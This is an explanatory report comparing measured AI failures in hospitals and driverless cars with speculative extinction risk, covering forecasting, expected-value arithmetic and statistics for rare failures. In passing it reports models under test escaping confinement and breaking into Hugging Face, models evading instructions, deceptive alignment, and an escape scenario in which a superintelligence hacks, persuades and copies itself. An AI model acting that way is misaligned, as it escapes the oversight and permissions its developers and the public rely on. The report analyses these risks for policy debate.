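# Documented AI failures in medicine and transport versus speculative extinction risk: which should come first

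## Two views of which AI risks come first

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps doctors reach diagnoses and steers cars on public roads, and some of its errors have injured or killed people. Several companies that build the most advanced systems warn that later versions could escape human control and, at worst, wipe out humanity. People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about which of these problems should get research, public money and new laws first. Some give priority to failures that investigators can count, in hospitals, cars and elsewhere, while others focus on harms that nobody could undo, arguing that no one would be left after an extinction to correct the mistake.

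The dispute is at least ten years old. It became front-page news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said his former employers were gambling with everyone's lives. Much of the argument since then has depended on words that both sides use loosely.

### The terms

A *life-or-death system*, which engineers usually call a "safety-critical system", is one whose error can directly kill or seriously injure someone. The term covers the software that controls a driverless car but not a program that recommends films.

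A *documented failure* is an error of a deployed or tested AI system that has been recorded in an investigation, registry or study. Crawford and Calo described one from medicine in a 2016 commentary in *Nature*. Researchers had studied a machine-learning model (a program that finds patterns in past records) that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. The model worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as people who had needed further care, and the model learned to treat them as safe.

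*Reliability* is how consistently a system does what it should under stated conditions. Engineers express it as a failure rate, such as failures per flight, per mile or per patient. Capability is the best a system can do. One success is enough to demonstrate a capability, but measuring reliability requires counting failures over a known number of attempts. Nobody doubted that the Space Shuttle could carry seven people into orbit, but estimates of how often it would fail differed widely. The philosopher Huw Price recalls in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at about one in 100. If a shuttle launched every day, the managers' figure would mean losing one about every 270 years, and the engineers' figure would mean losing one about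 every three months.

AI systems can succeed at hard tasks and fail at routine ones, and users find it hard to predict which tasks they will fail. In 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, a task that normally takes specialist skill, as Ball recounts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The same year an analyst in a US special operations command used a chatbot for a routine report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely reported that it included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding when officials discovered the error, according to CNN reporting that Branko Marcetic retells in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). Two incidents with different systems can't show how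 common such failures are, but they illustrate why a hospital or an air force can infer little about how a system will handle an ordinary task from its success at a hard one.

Large numbers of scans make this worse. A program that reads 995 of every 1,000 scans correctly would look excellent in a demonstration, but a hospital group with 10,000 scans a week would get 50 wrong readings in that time. If they all fell on one kind of patient, as with asthma patients in the pneumonia model, the average accuracy would not show it.

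*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not it includes extinction. If the boarding of the Chinese ship had led to a war between two nuclear powers, an unreliable chatbot would have helped to cause a catastrophe. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the scenario people usually have in mind, a superintelligent AI, which outperforms humans at nearly everything, pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it.

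### From 2016 to 2024

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote their commentary, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, in the week that the White House published a report on the future of AI, having helped to organise the workshops behind it. They accepted that AI does not necessarily make worse decisions than people do. But they objected that hospitals and courts had already adopted AI systems without an agreed way to assess their lasting effects, while public debate dwelt on hypothetical cases such as a superintelligence that destroys us or a driverless car that must choose whom to run over. They pointed out that asking whom the car should hit does little to help decide how safe it must be before it goes on the road. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Crawford and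 Calo wanted researchers to study each system together with its surroundings, which for the pneumonia model included the hospital's guidelines and the insurance policies that shape patient records.

Crawford and Calo were mainly addressing other researchers. By 2023 the argument had reached governments, because the heads of the leading companies had publicly warned of extinction. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling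 with malicious use and misinformation at the same time, and the organisers did not ask anyone to ignore present harms.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, criticized the extinction warnings. As Price quotes them, *Nature*'s editors compared the warnings to a magician's "sleight of hand" and added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The point about firms benefiting was new, since Crawford and Calo had complained only about what researchers focused on.

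In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The journalist Julia Angwin wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* (2023) that many regulators remained distracted by far-off disasters while self-driving cars were doing harm in plain view. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argued in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that a car that tracks pedestrians badly can kill without being superintelligent. Brauner and Chan (2023) declined to choose between the two concerns, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people who fear an eventual catastrophe should talk about present harms too.

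The term "present harms" covers many things in this debate. Hanna and Bender include wrongful arrest, housing discrimination, wage theft and misinformation, and other critics add lost jobs, fraud and environmental damage. Of these, this report considers only failures that injure or kill. Deaths and injuries can be compared with extinction most directly because they are measured in the same unit, and it is easiest to check for them the claim that present harms can be counted.

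### The quarrel of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped their confinement and accessed real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Then, on 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

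Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives express milder fears in public than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to develop the technology first. He hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

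Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The affair was awkward for the left-wing press because its writers took both sides. In *The Nation*, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) called for fear and aggressive regulation, while *Jacobin* ran two attacks on the extinction story within ten days.

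Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had produced no emails, no example of managers ignoring a warning and no dangerous project that anyone could shut down. She also faulted him for offering nothing to act on, which is less fair because he had suggested a ban. The lack of documents matters because Coxon was a witness to what his colleagues believed, which is only indirect evidence about what AI will do.

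Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, built his reply on this distinction. Coxon had just appeared with the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of the mood inside the companies. But he did not accept that engineers who understand models therefore understand wars, or how a whole species might die. He had never seen anyone from that camp explain with any sophistication how a superintelligence with a motive to kill every human being would manage to do it. But a few weeks later he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

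Philip Ball, a science writer, thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but that journalists had not questioned them hard enough. He wrote that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's less alarming account of the Hugging Face break-in, which Coxon had called a warning shot. In Mitchell's account, engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time had they been watching. The two readings are compatible, since the model went where its makers had told it not to go, using access they had failed to block. In October, Ball widened his complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry had been allowed for years to set the terms on which everyone else discusses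 its products.

Marcetic called the whole debate beside the point, though he did not dismiss rogue agents or superintelligence. He argued in Jacobin that AI already does grave damage because it is full of errors and institutions have rushed to use it anyway. Besides the Chinese ship, he cited an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly used an AI tool called Maven to cut target selection from hours to a few minutes, and had assumed that it would catch any mistakes. The people who skipped the checks are as much a part of the explanation as the software.

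### Three positions that are easy to confuse

Critics of talk about extinction risk hold at least three different views, though they often sound as if they agree. An answer to one view may not address the others.

Some think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, put it well under 1 per cent and below the odds of an asteroid strike. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann that the doomers are mistaken (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026). Hanna and Bender call the extinction risk a fantasy.

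Price objects that this view needs far more certainty than its holders have shown. He argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude ceiling for a risk to the whole species, he suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. One per cent is 100,000 times higher than that, so putting the risk at "well under 1 per cent" is not enough to dismiss it. An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone halt anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are nowhere near tiny, but this reply relies heavily on estimates like Hubinger's, whose basis Ball questions. The rule is also only a test of when to take a risk seriously, not of whether that risk should come first.

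Others think that the danger is real but less urgent. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. The company heads had not done so, which suggested that most signatories presumably thought runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Meanwhile, people could start reducing present harms immediately, and a society that will not do so gives little reason for confidence that it will handle harder problems later.

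Part of this reasoning is now weaker. By 2026 insiders were saying that they did expect the danger within years, and Coxon, in describing the race, explains how people can keep building a technology they fear. Their conduct is therefore a poor guide to their beliefs. The point about what people can fix now still holds, because it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

A third group accepts that the risk may be real but holds that talking about it serves the industry. Lazar and colleagues also belong to this group, because they feared that company leaders were proposing rules that would cement their own power. Many who say that talk of the risk serves the industry also consider the risk negligible. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives advertise superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty,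 unreliable systems" and lobby to regulate themselves. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as a demand for investment.

Coxon insists that this was not a marketing stunt, but Marcus's criticism is about the effects of such warnings, not the motives behind them. He says that venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone predicts the end of the world, which could happen even if the predictions are sincere. But investors also respond to sales and technical progress, so a warning did not necessarily cause the investment that followed it. And a company that profits from a warning may still be right about the danger.

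## The argument for putting documented failures first

The case for dealing with recorded failures first has to hold up even if everyone who warns about extinction is sincere. Its supporters rarely write the reasoning out in full, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI in life-or-death systems already fails, at rates that people can measure and reduce.
2. Nobody has comparable evidence for the extinction scenarios.
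3. Attention, money and regulators' time are limited, so one concern gains at the other's expense.
4. Under such limits, harm that has already shown itself should come first.

Later sections test two factual questions, whether anyone can measure the failure rates and whether one concern takes attention from the other. Many critics assume that it does. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public debate and policy in September 2026, and estimated that this happens at least once a year. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence that this distraction occurs. The comparison of evidence and the rule about which concern comes first are matters for argument, and both depend on what counts as evidence for something that has never happened.

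### Lessons from self-driving cars

Mary "Missy" Cummings flew fighter jets for the US Navy and now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center. During her three years flying the F-18, whose computers move the control surfaces for the pilot, about one person a month died. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she attributes all of those deaths to problems between pilots and machines. In late 2021 she agreed to become senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. She drew five lessons from that job in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023).

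Cummings argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it. According to NHTSA, a driver's mistake was the last event in the chain leading to 94 per cent of accidents, and that chain could also include poor lighting or a badly designed road. Supporters of driverless cars often wrongly cite the figure as the share of accidents that drivers cause. A mistake in code goes unnoticed until a particular situation triggers it. Cummings blamed faulty software when a Pony.ai driverless car hit a sign in October 2021 and when a TuSimple lorry hit a concrete barrier six months later.

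The failures are also hard to predict. Nobody had anticipated phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the car behind may run into it. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and a year later Cummings still called the cause a mystery. A system that guesses from probabilities also does not detect when its guess is too poor to act on. Cummings gave the example of a Cruise robotaxi that stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted where an oncoming car would go.

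Her remaining lessons concern what happens after a company puts a system on the road. A model needs constant upkeep, because one trained on one city's buses may misjudge another's. Each car is also part of a traffic system. A self-driving car that can't resolve its uncertainty stops, which is sensible for that car but can hold up an ambulance. One driver was boxed in by 20 Cruise cars that had all lost their connection to the company.

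Cummings wanted regulators to set limits on where and how such systems may operate, and to hire people who understand them. She did not want a ban on driverless cars, and she called demands for a ban or even a pause on AI irresponsible. She counted at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to AI in American vehicles since 2016. These deaths show that the failures are real, but calculating a rate would require knowing the miles driven.

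Cummings explained why she expects such failures in an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She described machine-learning programs as brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions depart from a narrow set of assumptions. For example, a vision program learns which arrangements of light and dark edges go with the label "stop sign". Researchers got one to read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit by putting four black and white stickers on it. A driver who sees half a lane marking under snow, by contrast, works out from experience where the rest must be. Cummings called this top-down reasoning and thought machine learning lacked it.

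The practical part of the paper is about demonstrations. NASA rates new technology on a nine-level scale. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7 it has worked in a realistic one. For a driverless car, that is roughly the difference between sunny, well-marked roads in Arizona and ordinary roads in all weathers. Cummings put driverless cars at level 6, regardless of what their makers' videos showed. She used the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary example. Versions of the 737 had flown for over 50 years, but she put the new control software at level 5 or 6. She held that a whole system is only as mature as its least mature part.

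In her Physics Today interview she extended the point to language models. Such a model can give two different answers to the same question, which helps with creative work, but she said that people in medicine, transport and defence do not appreciate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. She could think of no worse idea than putting language models in control of weapons. Her own research shows how engineers can measure a failure. Her team drove cars in hands-off mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles an hour a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. A carmaker can repeat the test after each software change to see whether the failures become rarer.

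Cummings's standards for testing have held up better than her view of what machines can do. In 2021 she classed driverless cars as prototypes. By December 2025 San Francisco had so many Waymo cars that they gridlocked the city when a power cut left them waiting for their remote operators. In 2023 she mocked the "Chicken Littles" who claimed that machines could outsmart humans, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the argument for putting documented failures first doesn't depend on her low opinion of machine reasoning, because a system that can get past security engineers may still miss a pedestrian. The argument also requires a comparison with extinction risk, which Cummings, whose subject is whether a machine is ready for use, hardly attempts.

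### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do make the comparison. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) likens AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which they corrected the misunderstanding that "normal" means mundane or predictable.

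Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a slow pace are most convincing for life-or-death systems. A program can become better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, where a mistake can hurt someone. Driving, collecting data and improving the cars has therefore taken more than two decades. They call this the capability-reliability gap. They also see it in medicine, where a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

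They class catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it could happen and further observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will.

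In the best-known story of misalignment, a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a machine that much power before it had done smaller jobs well. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

This argument answers the concern about machines that fail openly, but it is weaker against a machine that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, since developers already test for it and can examine a model's internal workings. But developers have not always kept up. In *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Ortutay (2026) recounts a series of cases AI companies disclosed in 2026 in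 which models appeared to evade human instructions, although critics blamed many of these cases on lax security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* with a position they place between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

They have also made the whole framework conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as an example. The standard extinction scenario includes that step, so the framework cannot rule the scenario out. It can only support the claim that the scenario has not yet begun.

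Narayanan and Kapoor also support this argument less than they first seem to, because they do not rank accidents in hospitals and cars as the most important risks. They call social risks, such as inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, far more important than catastrophe. To prevent accidents, they rely largely on companies' own incentives, with regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four driverless-car developers, has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They attribute the difference to safety, but four companies provide little evidence. A crash is also easy to trace to the car's maker, whereas a patient misdiagnosed by a program may never find out.

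### Where a probability of extinction could come from

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor asked how anyone could arrive at a figure like Hubinger's 10 per cent. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of politics, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

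These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to show on the graph. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

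A forecaster's track record would be a poor guide to whether to believe their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. On everyday questions the two would score almost identically. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better. So a forecaster could treat one-in-a-million dangers as one-in-a-hundred for a whole career and keep an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it.

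Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can see who keeps getting AI progress right, and that they are useful alongside scenario planning. But this mainly supports forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted. A reader commenting beneath their essay made the more awkward point that a risk nobody can estimate can't be called small either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high.

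Recorded failures can't establish the probability of extinction from AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, and people are worried about systems that do not exist yet.

Nobody has evidence about extinction comparable to a crash rate, and nobody could have it in advance. This lack of evidence shows that the risk is unknown, not that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence might come too late to be useful.

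### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Waiting would be reasonable if we could rely on the evidence to arrive in time. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that it would. They reason that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the environment, and that AI cannot currently do any of these on its own. It depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, and a superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to keep people alive.

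Before an AI could do without humans, someone would have to automate mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the logistics between them. In 2023 Richards and colleagues thought that robotics was advancing far more slowly than software. To kill very large numbers of people, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build and hand over. Richards and colleagues describe these steps as natural checkpoints, because each would be a warning that people could see and act on.

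Those who would put documented failures first do not call extinction from AI impossible, and they want some research on it to continue. They object to making it a global priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also think that flawed and fairly stupid AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause mass deaths, for example if someone connected it to a nuclear strike system.

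Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the checkpoints argument as a series of premises and tested them. They divided the checkpoints into those that come before anyone builds a superintelligence and those that come after. They considered the later ones unlikely to work, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, break into weapons systems, and leave copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

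This criticism relies heavily on defining the machine as having every ability an escape would require, without giving the practical detail that Marcus had asked for. A program that plans brilliantly still needs a person or robot to repair the power station. But Richards and colleagues had agreed to assume, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence exists, and on that assumption it is hard to be confident that the off switch would work.

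The criticism of the earlier checkpoint is stronger because it depends on things that have already happened. Developers would stop before building something dangerous only if they recognised the danger and all of them held back. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new models have shown abilities their makers did not predict, and that researchers still understand little of what goes on inside them. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments, no laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at that institute.) Coxon's account of companies racing because they distrust one another suggests that little had changed by 2026.

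A checkpoint is also useful only if someone is monitoring it, and by Mitchell's account nobody was watching during the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone who relies on warning signs therefore has a reason to fund people who define the signs in advance, watch for them, and have the authority to act on them, which means spending money before any catastrophe is evident.

### What a small chance of extinction is worth

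The rule that demonstrated harm should come first faces a simple arithmetical objection. Suppose that AI failures in hospitals, cars and elsewhere killed 1,000 people a year, a figure invented for the example. That would be 10,000 deaths in a decade. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a chance *p* of killing everyone amounts to 8.2 billion × *p* expected deaths. The two tolls are equal when

*p* = 10,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000012,

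or about 1.2 in a million per decade. If the chance of extinction is any higher than that, it costs more lives on average than the documented failures do.

Published estimates are far higher than the break-even figure. If the skilled forecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 is spread evenly over the decades, it comes to about 0.05 per cent per decade, roughly 400 times that figure. Documented failures would have to kill about 400,000 people a year to match it. The skilled forecasters were also the more optimistic group in the tournament, and this calculation counts only people alive now.

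One answer, on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is that the 0.05 per cent figure measures how much a group of people worry about AI rather than the risk itself, and multiplying it by 8.2 billion does not make it better founded. They warn that even a 1 per cent risk would seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, because billions of lives are at stake, so a government ought to know where the 1 per cent came from. This objection weakens the calculation but does not reverse its result. To conclude that documented failures kill more people, a critic would have to believe that the chance of extinction is below 1.2 in a million per decade, and that belief also needs support.

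A better answer is that a budget should compare how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent, not the total number of deaths. Suppose that a sum spent on testing medical software and driver assistance would prevent 100 of the 1,000 deaths a year, or 1,000 in a decade. To do as well, the same sum spent on extinction risk would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.12 in a million per decade. If the chance starts at 0.05 per cent, that is a reduction of only one part in 4,000, which seems easy to achieve.

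But nobody can tell whether a given project has reduced the chance of extinction. A carmaker that changes its software can repeat the dummy test and count the failures, but a laboratory that publishes a new alignment method can't observe whether the chance of extinction has fallen. The method might even raise it, for instance by giving a company the confidence to build something more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that policies restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make catastrophe more likely, because everyone would be exposed to the same weak points. When nobody knows whether a project or policy would raise or lower the risk, a larger number of lives at stake doesn't help anyone choose.

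The best reason for favouring documented failures seems to be that people can check whether the spending works. This reason is limited because it applies to any danger, so it would also support research on larger risks wherever that research has results people can verify. It doesn't support spending on well-documented failures that nobody knows how to prevent.

The calculation also faces the same objection as Price's rule, that a terrible enough story could justify almost anything. Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of hell outweighs everything else. Nobody can show that the probability of every such story is below one in a million, and some of the stories support opposite policies. For example, a person could equally claim that slowing AI down will deprive humanity of the cure for some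 future plague.

### The burden of proof

Price's fuller argument is that people who manage risks have never had good probabilities. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers that the seals could fail and cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with frost forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation. As Price notes, the engineers were right, though they had no large statistical trials to show him.

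The comparison has limits, some of which Price admits. Boisjoly had helped to design the rocket and knew which part would fail and in what weather. He also had a cheap remedy, which was to wait for a warmer day. People who warn about superintelligence can't say which part of a system will fail or under what conditions, and the remedies they propose are expensive.

Still, the case shows that a warning can deserve attention without a reliable number. Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas the idea that the right standard of proof depends on how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks extinction risk should be treated like a possible heart attack, so he demands a lot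 of certainty from anyone who wants to set it aside.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want restrictions must therefore justify the probabilities they rely on. A recorded death meets this standard much more easily than a forecast does. For example, a regulator that takes a car off the road after a series of crashes can show the public the crash reports.

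Each side is right about some measures. Coxon's suggested temporary ban on more capable models would stop many people from doing something they consider harmless or valuable, so it is fair to ask for strong evidence first. Research grants and whistleblower protection, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, impose little on anyone, so they need less evidence.

If Price's threshold of one in 10 million applied to a decade, it would amount to about 80 expected deaths a year, well below the hypothetical toll of 1,000. A risk that small would be worth investigating, but preventing car crashes could still get the larger budget. Astronomers treated the asteroid YR4 similarly. They kept measuring its path while the chance of a collision was about 2 per cent, and this did not require giving up road safety.

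## How much evidence it takes to measure a rare failure

The case for putting documented failures first depends on being able to measure them. This is easy when a system fails often. Cummings's tests with an inflatable dummy, for example, took only a couple of hundred runs. Fatal failures are usually much rarer, and the rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to estimate its rate.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of miles, patients or hours over which they happened. Measuring it requires defining what counts as a failure and noticing each one. The trials must also resemble the use that people care about, and the system must stay the same throughout. The last two conditions are especially hard to meet for AI systems.

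### The rule of three

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 such patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. This doesn't show that the risk is zero, but it limits how large the risk could plausibly be.

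Let *p* be each patient's chance of an arrest, and assume that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. The chance that *n* patients in a row come through safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

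*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

For the hospital, the upper limit is therefore about 3 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports an operation with no complications.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, because a drug that never harms the liver would produce the same result. Reading it as an estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in official drug labelling.

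### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

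When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and killed nobody. By the rule of three, that record showed only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers.

A car whose true death rate was half the human one could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and its chance of causing none would be only about 22 per cent. The company could continue the test after a death, but to support the same claim it would need about 435 million miles in total with one death and about 580 million with two.

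Those distances only set an upper limit on the rate. Estimating the rate, or showing that it is lower than that of human drivers, takes much longer, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show. The times are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What is counted | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, if it is similar to the human one | To show a rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower |
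|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes so many miles because a small count varies a lot by chance, which means a precise rate requires many deaths. If a fleet causes *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96 × √*x*. For that margin to be a fifth of *x*, the fleet has to cause about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

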